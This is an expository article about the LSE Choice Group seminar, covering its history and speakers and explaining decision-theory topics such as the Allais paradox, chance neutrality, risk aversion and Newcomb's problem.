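# The LSE Choice Group: its seminar and its work on rational choice

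## What the Choice Group is and how its seminar has run

The LSE Choice Group consists of philosophers, political scientists and economists, most of them at the London School of Economics and Political Science (LSE), who study rational decision making. According to LSE's *Regular Research Groups*, they share an interest in the theory of how people should decide, alone or together, and in using it on problems in politics, society and the economy. This interest covers both decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it believes and values, and social choice theory, the study of how to combine the preferences, judgments or welfare of several people into one verdict. The group runs a seminar, open to everyone, on most Wednesday evenings in term.

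The group is based at the Centre for Philosophy of Natural and Social Science (CPNSS), a research institute that dates from 1990. CPNSS works closely with LSE's Department of Philosophy, Logic and Scientific Method but has its own governing structure, as its director Roman Frigg explains in *Spotlight on Research*. It runs twelve research projects, on subjects from the philosophy of physics to voting power, and each year it holds about 100 events and hosts 30 to 40 visiting scholars. The Choice Group is one of its several standing seminars. The Sigma Club covers the philosophy of physics, and Conjectures and Refutations covers the branches of science that fall outside both the Sigma Club and the Choice Group. In practice, this leaves the Choice Group with economics and the other sciences of choice.

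### The group's history

LSE gives no founding date for the Choice Group and names no convenor, though it does record that Michael Redhead founded the Sigma Club at Cambridge in 1987 and that the club moved to London ten years later. The earliest trace of the Choice Group is "Reaching a consensus", a paper by the LSE philosopher Richard Bradley, which CPNSS published in 2007 as volume 3, number 3 of an LSE Choice Group working paper series. It is listed in LSE's *Items where department is "Centre for Philosophy of Natural and Social Sciences"*, a catalogue of the centre's output. Volume 4 came a year later and included *Desire-as-belief revisited* (2008), by Bradley and Christian List, a political theorist and philosopher then at LSE. If the volumes were annual from the start, the first appeared in 2005, but this is weak evidence of the group's age, since it could have met for years before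 starting the series.

The group next appears in connection with a workshop on decision theory in London on 29 September 2010. *Workshop on Decision Theory* (2010), a notice from the Institute for Logic, Language and Computation (ILLC) in Amsterdam, lists six speakers: James Joyce, David Etlin, Richard Bradley, Jason Alexander, Christian List and Franz Dietrich. For details, it refers readers to the Choice Group's web page, which CPNSS then filed under its core research projects.

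By early 2011 the group, or at least a network around it, also had public funding. Bradley's *Links*, a page he last modified on 15 February 2011, has separate entries for the Choice Group and for an "AHRC Funded Choice Group Network". The AHRC is the Arts and Humanities Research Council, a British public funder. No other record of the grant is known, so its size, dates and the other members of the network remain unknown.

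LSE's monthly calendars list the seminar's speakers and dates from autumn 2013. The earliest, LSE's *Choice Group* (2013), has a speaker every Wednesday from 30 October to 27 November. Recordings begin in 2017. Ewan Rodgers's *Choice Group Videos* (2018), which LSE kept extending after Rodgers posted it, lists 28 talks given between 15 February 2017 and 23 March 2022. These are only a fraction of the meetings. For example, the list includes none of the five sessions on the October 2017 calendar, which also covers the neighbouring weeks.

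During the Covid-19 pandemic the seminar moved online. In April 2021 LSE's *Centre for Philosophy of Natural and Social Science* advertised an online talk by Bradley, "Chance as the Guide to Life", for 5 May. Meetings later returned to campus with a video link. Joe Horton, a philosopher at University College London (UCL), gave a hybrid talk on 11 December 2024, according to LSE's *Choice Group Seminar by Joe Horton (UCL)* (2024). LSE announced another by Luke Elson of the University of Reading for 2 April 2025. Horton spoke again on 8 October 2025. Speakers in 2026 have included Alex Voorhoeve of LSE and Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher at Bristol. The latest session on record is Pettigrew's, which his *Talks* lists for 4 February 2026.

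### How a session works

The group meets in room LAK 2.06 of the Lakatos Building, from 4:30 to 6 pm. It used to start an hour later. LSE's *Desiring what one believes to be good* (2014), the notice for a talk that December, lists the hours as 5:30 to 7 pm, as does LSE's *Regular and Annual Events*. Entry is free and needs no registration. For recent sessions, LSE has often announced the title and abstract only on the day, through a newsletter, though visitors may know the speaker's name earlier.

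LSE routinely records the talks and puts edited footage on its website and YouTube channel. According to LSE's *Choice Group Seminar by Joe Horton (UCL)* (2025), the camera films only the speaker and the slides, and the recording includes questions asked during the talk but not the question period at the end. The videos therefore show the speakers' own presentation of their arguments but very little of the criticism that followed. This is a real loss, because philosophical arguments often get their first serious test in discussion.

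Doctoral students regularly speak at the seminar. LSE's *Choice Group* (2016) lists two special student sessions, on 27 April and 4 May, with two speakers at each. Further student sessions followed on 18 October 2017 and 20 March 2019, and LSE's *Choice Group* (2024) lists a "PhD edition" on 9 October 2024. David Kinney, one of the two students who spoke in October 2017, was at the Santa Fe Institute when he returned three years later to speak on how to pool the credences, or degrees of belief, of a group's members.

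The group sometimes meets jointly with other organisations. On 25 October 2017 it joined the LJDM, a London network for research on judgment and decision making, at UCL, where Alison Fernandes of Warwick spoke on a "deliberative approach to causation" (LSE, *Choice Group*, 2017). On 27 May 2014 the group and a philosophy charity held a larger public event, a panel in an LSE lecture theatre. The panel's question was whether good decisions come from conscious reasoning, as philosophers have traditionally assumed, or whether people do better to trust their intuitions, as some psychological evidence suggests (Forum for European Philosophy, *Wise Choices*, 2014). List sat on the panel, and Katie Steele, then an associate professor at LSE, chaired it.

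### Bradley, List and Stefánsson

Bradley has the longest documented connection with the group, from the 2007 working paper to the present decade. LSE's page *Professor Richard Bradley* lists his fields as decision theory, formal epistemology (the mathematical study of belief and evidence) and social choice, and he is a Fellow of the British Academy. His book *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017) concerns choice under severe uncertainty by rational agents with limited powers of thought. He has also presented work at the seminar before publishing it. He spoke on "Social Ethics Under Ambiguity" on 28 October 2020 and published a paper of that title in the journal *Ethics* in 2022. He gave a talk on chance in May 2021, and his research page, *Richard Bradley*, dates the corresponding article in the *Journal of Philosophy* to 2025.

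List's connection with the group runs from the 2008 paper through the 2010 workshop to the public panel of May 2014. While at LSE he also led a CPNSS project with Franz Dietrich, an economist and regular co-author. LSE's *Reasons, rationality and choice* describes the project as funded by the Leverhulme Trust and its aim as a theory of choice that models the reasons behind what people choose. List has since moved to Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, according to the author profile attached to his paper with Bradley.

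Orri Stefánsson took his doctorate at LSE. He defended his thesis in 2014, according to his biographical page, *H. Orri Stefánsson*, and LSE's *Stefansson, Hlynur* gives its title as "Decision theory and counterfactual evaluation". That autumn he was at the Collège d'études mondiales in Paris and returned to address the seminar twice. On 8 October he spoke on "Chance Egalitarianism", a view about how to share out chances as well as goods, according to LSE's *Choice Group* calendar for October 2014. On 3 December he spoke on whether desire is a kind of belief about what is good, a problem Bradley and List had written about in 2008. No record lists him as a convenor of the seminar. He and Bradley published six joint papers between 2015 and 2025, on topics including chance, risk and fairness. Stefánsson is now a professor of practical philosophy at Stockholm University.

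Other speakers recur in the calendars over many years. Mike Otsuka spoke on pensions in 2014 and 2018, while at LSE, and returned from Rutgers in May 2024 to speak on when lotteries are fair. Steele returned in May 2025 from the Australian National University. The seminar has brought back people who once worked or studied at LSE, and has also hosted many speakers who came once.

### The range of subjects

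Much of the programme is about ethics, particularly how to compare outcomes that distribute benefits differently. On 30 October 2013 Larry Temkin of Rutgers gave a talk called "Rethinking the Good", which is also the title of his 2012 book. In it he questions a principle most people take for granted, that if one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third. Four weeks later Hilary Greaves of Oxford spoke on "Antiprioritarianism". Prioritarians hold that a benefit of a given size matters more the worse off its recipient is. In November 2014 Shlomi Segall of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem asked where the badness of inequality lies, in a talk listed in LSE's *Choice Group* calendar as "Bad for Whom?".

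Wlodek Rabinowicz, of Lund and LSE, presented "Incommensurability Meets Risk" on 25 May 2016, combining ethics with the theory of risk. Two options are usually called incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. Suppose a student cannot rank a career in law against one in music. If the two were equally good, a slightly higher salary in law would settle the choice. Often it does not, and philosophers take this as a sign that the careers were never equally good. When there is also risk, and each choice yields only some probability of each career, it is no longer obvious what a rational person may do.

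Other speakers work on belief. Jason Konek of Bristol spoke on 5 February 2014 about what LSE's *Choice Group* calendar for February 2014 calls "epistemic bribe-taking". Accuracy-first epistemology, which judges beliefs by how close they come to the truth, might seem to tell a person to take such a bribe by accepting one false belief in exchange for many true ones. Julia Staffel of Colorado spoke on 20 January 2021 on "Updating Incoherent Credences". The standard rule for learning, conditionalization, requires that after learning some evidence a person's new credence in a hypothesis equal their old credence in it on the supposition of that evidence. One argument for the rule is that a person who plans to break it will accept a series of bets, each of which they consider fair, that together guarantee a loss. The argument usually assumes that the person's credences obey the laws of probability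 to begin with. Staffel's talk was about extending it to people whose credences break those laws, as nearly everyone's do.

Other talks have been about groups. On 18 May 2016, Erik Olsson of Lund proposed treating links between web pages as votes and applying theorems like Condorcet's to them. Condorcet's eighteenth-century theorem shows that if voters judge independently, and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority becomes more likely to be right as the number of voters grows. On 26 October 2022, Kevin Zollman of Carnegie Mellon spoke about a less welcome effect of numbers, using the example of pluralistic ignorance, according to LSE's *Choice Group* (2022). In pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group privately reject a norm but each supposes that the others accept it, so the norm can survive even if everyone is rational.

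The seminar also extends well beyond philosophy. In June 2014, LSE's *Choice Group* calendar listed talks by Roberto Veneziani, an economist at Queen Mary, on equality of opportunity and, a week later, Melody Zhifang Ni, from Imperial College's medical faculty, on the risks of misjudging the position of a patient's feeding tube. In October 2021, Heather Browning of LSE gave a talk assessing measures of animal welfare.

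The seminar has seldom covered algorithms. On 27 March 2019 Silvia Milano, then at Oxford, spoke about the ethics of recommender systems, the software that selects which films, articles or products to show a user. Her title began "What is a good recommendation?" (LSE, *Choice Group*, 2019). On 8 May 2024 Henrik Kugelberg of LSE spoke on "Responsibility for algorithmic injustice" (LSE, *Choice Group* calendar, May 2024). Both subjects fit the group's older concerns, since recommender systems rely on assumptions about what users prefer, and blame for a decision is harder to assign when no single person made it.

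### Preference, credence and utility

Most of these talks assume familiarity with a few technical terms. The first is preference, a comparison in which an agent ranks one option above another. Steele and Stefánsson's *Decision theory* (2020), an encyclopedia entry, summarizes normative decision theory as setting out the criteria that a rational agent's preferences should satisfy. Two standard criteria are completeness and transitivity. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Incommensurable careers raise doubts about completeness, and arguments like Temkin's raise doubts about transitivity.

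A credence is a degree of belief, measured from 0 (certainty that something is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). If exactly one of a set of possibilities must be true, a rational agent's credences in them add up to 1. Credence and preference are different kinds of attitude on the traditional account, which goes back to David Hume. Bradley and List describe a belief as reflecting the weight a proposition has in the agent's picture of the world, and a desire as reflecting the degree to which the agent prefers the proposition to be true.

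Utility is a number that measures how much an agent values an outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. In choice under uncertainty, the sizes of the differences between these numbers matter as well as their order, because the agent has to weigh a large gain that may not come against a smaller one that will.

The usual way of doing so is to compute expected utility: take each possible outcome of an option, multiply its utility by its probability, and add up the results. In symbols, where the possible states of the world are S1, S2 and so on, c is the agent's credence and u the utility of the outcome,

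EU(A) = c(S1) × u(A in S1) + c(S2) × u(A in S2) + …

On the standard theory, the agent should choose the option for which this sum is highest. *Supposition and Choice* specifies that the probabilities are those the agent arrives at by supposing that the option is chosen.

Suppose someone wants to hear a talk in London and can either travel or watch on Zoom. Being in the room is worth 10 to her, watching on Zoom 7, and sitting in a stranded train 0. Her credence that the trains will fail is 0.2, whether or not she sets out. Travelling then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. Zoom gives her 7 whether or not the trains run, so she should travel. If her credence in a failure were 0.3, the two options would tie at 7, and above that she should stay at home.

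The figure of 7 needs justification, because the outcomes would be in the same order if Zoom were worth 9, but then she should stay at home from the start. Decision theorists fix such numbers by looking at preferences between gambles. They set the best outcome at 10 and the worst at 0, then consider a gamble between the two and ask what probability of the best outcome would make her indifferent between the gamble and Zoom for certain. If her answer is 0.7, Zoom has a utility of 0.7 × 10 = 7. The end points 0 and 10 are arbitrary, like the numbers assigned to freezing and boiling on a temperature scale. Doubling every utility and adding 5 turns the three outcomes into 25, 19 and 5, and travelling still has the higher expected utility, by 21 to 19.

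## What a rational preference may take into account: reasons and chances

Expected utility theory lets people value outcomes however they like, but it fixes how those values combine under risk. Bradley and Stefánsson's work starts from two cases in which sensible people seem to break this rule.

### The Allais and Diamond cases

The French economist Maurice Allais published the first case in 1953. *What Is Risk Aversion?* (Stefánsson and Bradley, 2017) presents it as a choice between lotteries with 100 numbered tickets, where one ticket, drawn at random, determines the prize.

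| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| L2 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| L3 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| L4 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |

Many people choose L2 over L1 but L3 over L4. Both choices are easy to understand. L2 guarantees a million dollars, and a 1% risk of getting nothing seems too great to accept for a chance of winning five million. In the second pair, people will probably get nothing either way, so an extra 1% risk matters less and the bigger prize is more tempting.

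Yet no set of utilities makes both choices maximise expected utility. Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Choosing L2 over L1 requires

u(1) > 0.01 × u(0) + 0.10 × u(5) + 0.89 × u(1)

and taking 0.89 × u(1) from both sides leaves

0.11 × u(1) > 0.01 × u(0) + 0.10 × u(5).

Choosing L3 over L4 requires

0.90 × u(0) + 0.10 × u(5) > 0.11 × u(1) + 0.89 × u(0)

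and taking 0.89 × u(0) from both sides leaves

0.01 × u(0) + 0.10 × u(5) > 0.11 × u(1),

which contradicts the first result. The trouble comes from tickets 12–100. Within each pair they pay the same whichever lottery one picks, so on the standard theory they cancel out, and what remains of the two choices is identical.

The economist Peter Diamond devised the second case in 1967, as an objection to John Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism. *Fairness and risk attitudes* (Bradley and Stefánsson 2023) uses a version in which a hospital has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, who need it equally, would benefit equally and have waited equally long. Many people think the hospital should toss a coin rather than give the kidney to Ann. But if a kidney for either patient has a utility of 10, the toss has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10, the same as giving it to Ann, so the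 theory gives the hospital no reason to toss the coin.

### Giving up chance neutrality

Stefánsson and Bradley handle both cases by dropping an assumption they call chance neutrality. It holds that once an agent knows whether something has happened, the chance it had of happening should no longer matter to her. A chance here is an objective probability, not anyone's degree of belief. If chance neutrality is right, a lottery winner has no reason to care whether her odds of winning were one in ten or one in ten billion.

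In *How Valuable are Chances?*, Stefánsson and Bradley (2015) describe a mountaineer who does not want to die or be injured but sees little worth in a climb without those risks. For her, the risk is part of what makes the climb an achievement. They argue that excitement alone doesn't explain her preference, because she would value a simulated climb much less even if it were just as exciting.

To make room for such attitudes they use the decision theory of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in which people believe and desire the same kind of thing, namely propositions. An agent has a credence P and a desirability V for each proposition. If A could be true in several mutually exclusive ways, A1, A2 and so on, its desirability is the average of theirs, weighted by how likely each is given A:

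V(A) = V(A1) × P(A1 given A) + V(A2) × P(A2 given A) + …

Jeffrey's original theory cannot easily represent the Allais and Diamond preferences. Stefánsson and Bradley add propositions about chances to the theory, such as "Bob has a half chance of the kidney", so that an agent can find a chance desirable in its own right. They have also tried adding a different kind of proposition, about what would have happened otherwise.

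Including chances makes it possible to show exactly what chance neutrality does. Let L be the proposition that outcomes A1, A2 and so on have chances a1, a2 and so on.

1. By Jeffrey's formula, V(L) is the sum of V(Ai and L) × P(Ai given L) over all the outcomes.
2. By the Principal Principle, due to the philosopher David Lewis, an agent who knows the chance of an event should set her credence to match. So P(Ai given L) = ai.
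3. By chance neutrality, V(Ai and L) = V(Ai).

So V(L) is the sum of ai × V(Ai), which is the expected utility rule for known chances. Anyone who accepts the first two steps but thinks the rule is too strict must reject the third step.

A theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin gives them a further reason to think the rule too strict. Suppose someone would turn down an even bet to lose $100 or win $125 whenever she has less than $300,000. If the rule holds and each extra dollar is always worth less to her than the one before, then with $290,000 she must also turn down an even bet to lose $600 or win $36 billion. Almost nobody would refuse that second bet, though plenty of people would refuse the first.

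Without the third step, the Allais choices become consistent. Suppose that nothing, $1 million and $5 million have desirabilities of 0, 10 and 12. Under chance neutrality, L1 comes to 10.1 and L2 to 10, while L3 comes to 1.2 and L4 to 1.1, so the agent should choose L1 and L3. Now suppose that ending up with nothing is much worse for her if she had a 99% chance of a fortune, so that this outcome has a desirability of −20. L1 drops to 9.9, below L2. L3 and L4 don't change, because in those lotteries she expected to get nothing anyway. She then maximises desirability by choosing L2 and L3, as many people do.

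The kidney case works the same way. The hospital can give a desirability of 10 to "Ann gets the kidney and Bob had no chance" and 11 to "Ann gets the kidney and each had a half chance". If it gives the corresponding outcomes for Bob the same values, the toss is worth 11, which is better than giving the kidney to either patient outright, which is worth 10.

A concern for equal chances was presumably also behind Stefánsson's 2014 seminar talk, "Chance Egalitarianism". Stefánsson (2023), in *In Defence of Pigou–Dalton for Chances*, argues that, other things being equal, it is better to improve the survival chances of a person more likely to die than those of a person less likely to die. Like the coin toss, this conflicts with State Dominance, the principle that two options are equally good if they lead to equally good outcomes however the world turns out. Stefánsson replies that there is independent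 reason to reject the principle for social choices, because it stops a planner from properly respecting people's preferences.

### What risk aversion is

Economists usually call a person risk averse about money if she prefers a sure sum to any gamble with the same average payout, for example $50 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. The orthodox explanation is a utility function that flattens out as money increases, so that the second $50 adds less than the first. Stefánsson and Bradley object that this explanation fails to distinguish two motives. They borrow an example from the philosopher Bengt Hansson, in which a professional gambler owns one copy of a book he is fond of and refuses to swap it for an even chance of three copies or none. A decision analyst concludes that he must be risk averse. The gambler says this is nonsense, because he has almost no use for a second or third copy.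 Someone else might refuse the same swap because she hates risk, and the orthodox theory would represent them with the same utility function.

The philosopher Lara Buchak separates the two motives by adding a risk function, r, which converts probabilities into weights. For a gamble with two outcomes, where p is the probability of the better one, her formula is

value = u(worse) + r(p) × (u(better) − u(worse)).

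Suppose two people value money in proportion to its amount, but one will pay up to $5 for an even chance of $10 and the other only $3. Under expected utility theory, they cannot both be rational if they agree about the probabilities. On Buchak's theory, they can both be rational, with r(0.5) equal to 0.5 for the first person and 0.3 for the second.

The theory can also accommodate the Allais choices. With more than two outcomes, it weights each increase in utility from one prize to the next better one by r(p), where p is the probability of getting at least the better prize. Take r(p) = p² and utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for nothing, $1 million and $5 million. L2 is then worth 1, more than L1 at 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901, and L3 is worth 0.10² × 2 = 0.02, more than L4 at 0.11² = 0.0121.

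Stefánsson and Bradley have two complaints about this approach. One concerns ambiguity, which is uncertainty about the chances. Imagine one coin known to be fair and another that has either two heads or two tails, and you don't know which. Most people are equally confident of heads on either coin, yet many will pay more for a $10 bet on the fair one. Buchak's formula gives both bets the same value, because r(0.5) is the same for both.

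Bradley (2016), in *Ellsberg's Paradox and the value of chances*, explains this preference by supposing that chances, like money, can have diminishing marginal utility. Suppose that winning $10 for certain has a value of 1, and that a half chance of winning it has a value of 0.6. The fair coin gives the bettor a half chance, worth 0.6. The trick coin gives her either certainty or no chance, and the average of 1 and 0 is 0.5. Whether this counts against Buchak depends on whether it is rational to prefer the fair coin. Her theory implies that it is not, and Stefánsson and Bradley acknowledge that some philosophers will think this a strength of the theory.

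Stefánsson and Bradley also object to Buchak's claim that the risk function represents how an agent structures the realisation of her aims, rather than a belief or a desire. They accept her account of a desire as an attitude that people try to make the world fit, but point out that risk-averse people do try to make the world fit their attitude, by hedging and refusing bets. They conclude that risk aversion is a desire about how chances are distributed. This argument is weaker than their first, because someone who maximises expected utility also tries to make the world fit her averaging rule, yet it would be odd to call that rule one of her desires. Buchak could say the same of her risk function.

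On Stefánsson and Bradley's view, a half chance of a prize can be worth more than half as much as the prize itself without making people love gambling, because money has diminishing value too. If $100 is worth 1, a half chance of it 0.6 and a sure $50 0.7, the agent takes the $50 and still prefers the fair coin to the trick one. Experiments by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky show why both curves matter. The median subject valued a 5% chance of $100 at $14, a 50% chance at $36 and a 95% chance at $78, which is more than the expected payout for the small chance and less for the larger ones. Stefánsson and Bradley can fit this pattern if the value of chances rises faster than that of money at first and more slowly later. They see no reason to expect the same curve for every good, since a gambler who is cool-headed in the casino may be very cautious about his health.

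### The objection from finer descriptions

The philosopher John Broome has shown that one can often rescue a principle of rationality from a counterexample by describing the outcomes more finely. If "Ann gets the kidney fairly" and "Ann gets the kidney unfairly" are different outcomes, then preferring the coin toss is consistent with expected utility theory, and no new theory is needed. But this move has no obvious limit. With fine enough descriptions, one could make any preference look rational, and the theory would rule nothing out.

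Stefánsson and Bradley reply that Broome's move saves chance neutrality only in form. The toss is fair because each patient had a chance, so a description that mentions fairness reintroduces the chances. They note that Broome warns against using the move indiscriminately. They present their own theory as a principled version of it, which adds only objective chances to the outcomes.

This limits what can go into a description, but not how much an agent can value what is described. An agent who cared enough about winning against the odds could prefer a 20% chance of $100 to a 30% chance and still maximise desirability. Stefánsson and Bradley would call this irrational in someone who cares only about the money, but Jeffrey's formula does not restrict what an agent may care about. In their 2023 paper they concede that the theory may be too permissive without further constraints, which they leave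 for another occasion. Even so, under the theory an agent's attitude in one kind of choice can commit her in another. If chances have diminishing value for her, she must prefer the fair coin to the trick one.

### Fairness and keeping to a plan

In the 2015 paper, chances mattered because an agent might value them. The 2023 paper goes further and treats a chance as good for the person who has it, "whether or not she prefers it". This gives a hospital that only wants to do the most good a reason to toss the coin. If a kidney is worth 1 to each patient and a half chance is worth 0.6, the toss produces 1.2 in total, compared with 1 for giving the kidney to Ann. On Buchak's theory with r(p) = p², each half chance is worth only 0.25, so the toss produces 0.5. On her theory, the toss can still be better, but only if the hospital's aversion to inequality outweighs the patients' aversion to risk,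 and Bradley and Stefánsson see no independent reason to expect that.

The hardest claim to accept is that a patient who loses the toss and goes without a kidney was still better off for having had a chance. It also implies, awkwardly, that if chances are worth more to some people than to others, a biased lottery can do more good than a fair one. Bradley and Stefánsson accept this, but say planners should usually stick to equal chances, because they rarely know enough about people's attitudes to risk and should not reward people for becoming less cautious.

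In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* (2025), Bradley and Stefánsson respond to an older objection, that people with such preferences cannot stick to their own plans. Suppose the lottery organisers first announce whether the winning ticket is among numbers 12–100, and let people choose only if it is not. Both of Allais's problems then lead to the same choice, between $1 million for certain and a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. Anyone who plans to act on L2 in one problem and L3 in the other must treat identical choices differently or abandon a plan. Bradley and Stefánsson answer that such a person should plan to take the certain million in both problems, but can still prefer L3 if they must choose before any announcement. This means giving up the assumption, known as reduction, that a plan is worth as much as a one-off gamble with the same payoffs.

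In the kidney case, the objection is instead that if tossing the coin is so valuable, the hospital should toss it again after it lands in Bob's favour. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that a second toss would leave Bob with an overall chance of only one quarter and Ann with three quarters. Keeping to the first result preserves their equal chances. Here Bradley and Stefánsson keep reduction and give up the assumption that a choice should depend only on what can still happen.

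Both replies are plausible, but they make the theory less unified. In 2017 it was attractive mainly because a single idea about chances explained people's attitudes to both risk and ambiguity. By 2025, defending the theory against the charge of inconsistency required one argument for risk and ambiguity and another for fairness.

### Reasons and context

A person's choice might depend on more than the prize and its chances. Bradley called his talk at a 2016 Choice Group workshop "Risk as reason", according to LSE's programme, and a theory by Franz Dietrich and Christian List covers reasons in general. In *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (2016), Dietrich and List propose that a person attends to only some properties of the options, the "motivationally salient" ones, and chooses the option whose salient properties she most prefers. In *Reason-Based Rationalization* (2013), they call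 her ranking of combinations of properties her fundamental preference relation. Her preferences between particular options follow from it.

Suppose a guest is offered a small apple and a medium one, and she takes the small one. When her host offers the same two apples and a large one, she takes the medium one. Her choice between small and medium has reversed because of an apple she did not take. No fixed ranking of the three apples can produce both choices, since it would have to put small above medium and medium above small.

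An apple's size and whether it is the largest on offer explain the guest's choices. She thinks it rude to take the largest, and among the rest she prefers a bigger apple to a smaller one. She therefore leaves the medium apple in the first bowl, where it is the largest, and takes it from the second, where it is not. Her fundamental preferences are the same throughout, but one of the properties she cares about depends on the context. Context can also change which properties she cares about. Alone at home she might not think about manners, and would then take the largest apple every time.

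The worry about finer descriptions also applies here, because one could invent a property to fit any choice. But the explanation has content because the same properties and preferences have to explain the guest's choice from every bowl. If the host put out ten apples of different sizes, she should take the second largest, and the explanation would be wrong if she took the smallest.

This style of explanation treats the guest's concern for manners as a real feature of her mind, a view Dietrich and List call mentalism. They contrast it with behaviourism, on which a preference only summarises behaviour, so that preferring apples to oranges just means being disposed to choose apples. List defended mentalism in a 2016 conversation with the philosopher Catherine Herfeld, *In Favor of Mentalism in Economics*. If preferences only summarise choices, he argues, they cannot explain them, just as gravity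 would explain nothing if the word merely meant that objects attract each other. He adds that often no single ranking can summarise people's choices, as with the guest's. Physicists accept that forces and particles exist, though they don't observe them directly, because their best theories need them, and List thinks economists should treat beliefs and preferences the same way.

Herfeld put to List the behaviourist reply that economists mostly want to predict large-scale patterns, for which a description of how people behave is enough, and that they can leave the study of minds to psychologists. List grants that economists could reasonably use only people's choices as evidence, though this is not his own view, and he expects that the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer would hold some version of it. But a theory can be about more than the kind of evidence used to support it. Archaeologists,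 for example, use the pots and pans they dig up to draw conclusions about the rituals and politics of past societies.

The behaviourist reply is strongest when circumstances stay the same. A host who always puts out the same two apples can predict the guest's choice from her past choices, without knowing anything about her manners. Once there is a third apple, a host going only by those choices would expect her to keep taking the small one, and only someone who knows why she took it would expect her to switch.

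## Choosing when the act is evidence: Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, a person's prize depends on what someone has predicted she will choose. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969.

A woman can take an opaque box alone, or take it together with a transparent box that holds $1,000. Yesterday a predictor put $1 million in the opaque box if he expected her to take it alone, and nothing if he expected her to take both. She knows all this, and that he is right 99% of the time whichever choice people make.

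| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

### One box or two

According to evidential decision theory, one should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. The woman therefore weights each outcome by its probability given the act, as in Jeffrey's formula. If she values money in proportion to its amount, the sums are

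one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

and she should take one box.

According to causal decision theory, an agent should choose the act she can expect to cause the best outcome. The million is either in the box or not, and nothing she does now can change that. So she should evaluate both acts using the same credence, p, that the box is full. Taking one box is then worth p × 1,000,000, and taking both is worth p × 1,000,000 + 1,000. Taking both is better by 1,000 whatever p is.

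The two theories usually agree, because an act is usually evidence only for what it causes. When they disagree, more philosophers favour the causal theory. Evidentialists reply that most people who take one box leave as millionaires, while most who take both don't. The philosopher Arif Ahmed, who defends taking one box, devotes his chapter to this argument in *Newcomb's Problem*, the 2018 collection he edited.

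*On Dicing with Death*, an LSE undergraduate dissertation that Lu wrote with Bradley's guidance, sets out an answer from James Joyce, a philosopher at Michigan and a leading defender of the causal theory. Joyce replies that the millionaires had better options. They could have $1,000,000 or $1,001,000, while the others could have nothing or $1,000, and everyone would do better by taking both boxes. Joyce compares the acts open to one person, whereas evidentialists compare people who act differently, so neither side can refute the other just by repeating its comparison.

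### What counts as a Newcomb problem

Joyce spoke to the Choice Group on 28 November 2018. LSE's *Events for November 2018* (2018) lists his title as "Newcomb Problems and Pseudo-Newcomb Problems". Rodgers does not list a recording of the talk, but Joyce's chapter in Ahmed's collection has a similar title, "Deliberation and Stability in Newcomb Problems and Pseudo-Newcomb Problems".

Joyce sets five conditions for a true Newcomb problem, according to a review by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow (*Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*). One is that the chooser is certain she will take one box if and only if her brain was already in the one-box state, and likewise for two boxes. Another is that the prediction correlates with her brain state. Her act is then evidence about the prediction but doesn't cause it.

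These conditions exclude cases that other contributors to the collection call Newcomb problems. Huw Price and Yang Liu argue that the chooser should see her act as causing the earlier prediction, in which case a causal reasoner should also take one box. Reuben Stern suggests that a person who thinks she should take both boxes should also think that her choice may be unpredictable. On Joyce's definition, anyone who thinks her choice may be unpredictable is no longer facing Newcomb's problem.

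José Luis Bermúdez agrees with Joyce that the two theories must give different advice in a true Newcomb problem, but doubts that this ever happens in real life, because a realistic chooser can find out what there is to know about the prediction before she acts, and her act then gives her no new evidence. Joyce, by contrast, argues in his earlier paper *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* that people who are still deliberating are free to believe what they want about their own acts, and that Newcomb problems are counterexamples to evidential decision theory.

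The definition matters because critics have used similar cases against the causal theory. In Newcomb's problem, a causal reasoner can ignore how likely she is to take one box, because taking both is better regardless. In the critics' cases, presumably the "pseudo-Newcomb problems" of Joyce's title, the best act depends on what she expects to do.

### Death in Damascus

The oldest such case comes from the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper. A man in Damascus learns that Death has an appointment with him tomorrow, in either Damascus or Aleppo. Death chose the city long ago by predicting where the man would be. If they are in the same city, the man dies, and otherwise he lives for many years.

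Suppose that living is worth 10 and dying 0, and that Death predicts correctly 90% of the time. Let a be the man's credence that he will go to Aleppo. His credence that Death will be there is 0.9 × a + 0.1 × (1 − a), so on the causal theory

U(Aleppo) = 9 − 8a

U(Damascus) = 1 + 8a.

The more confident he is of going to one city, whether Aleppo or Damascus, the better the other looks, so any decision gives him a reason to change it.

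In *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (2009), Joyce argues that a causal reasoner should not act on the first calculation she makes. Expected utilities should guide her only once they reflect all her evidence about what her acts would cause, and in cases like this one her own inclinations are part of that evidence. He adopts a model of deliberation from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. At each step the agent works out the average utility of her acts, weighted by how likely she is to do each, and then raises her credence in acts that are better than this average and lowers it in those that are worse:

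new credence = old credence × (utility of the act ÷ average utility).

If the man starts out 75% sure that he will go to Aleppo, his deliberation runs as follows.

| Step | Credence in going to Aleppo | U(Aleppo) | U(Damascus) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.75 | 3 | 7 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| End | 0.5 | 5 | 5 |

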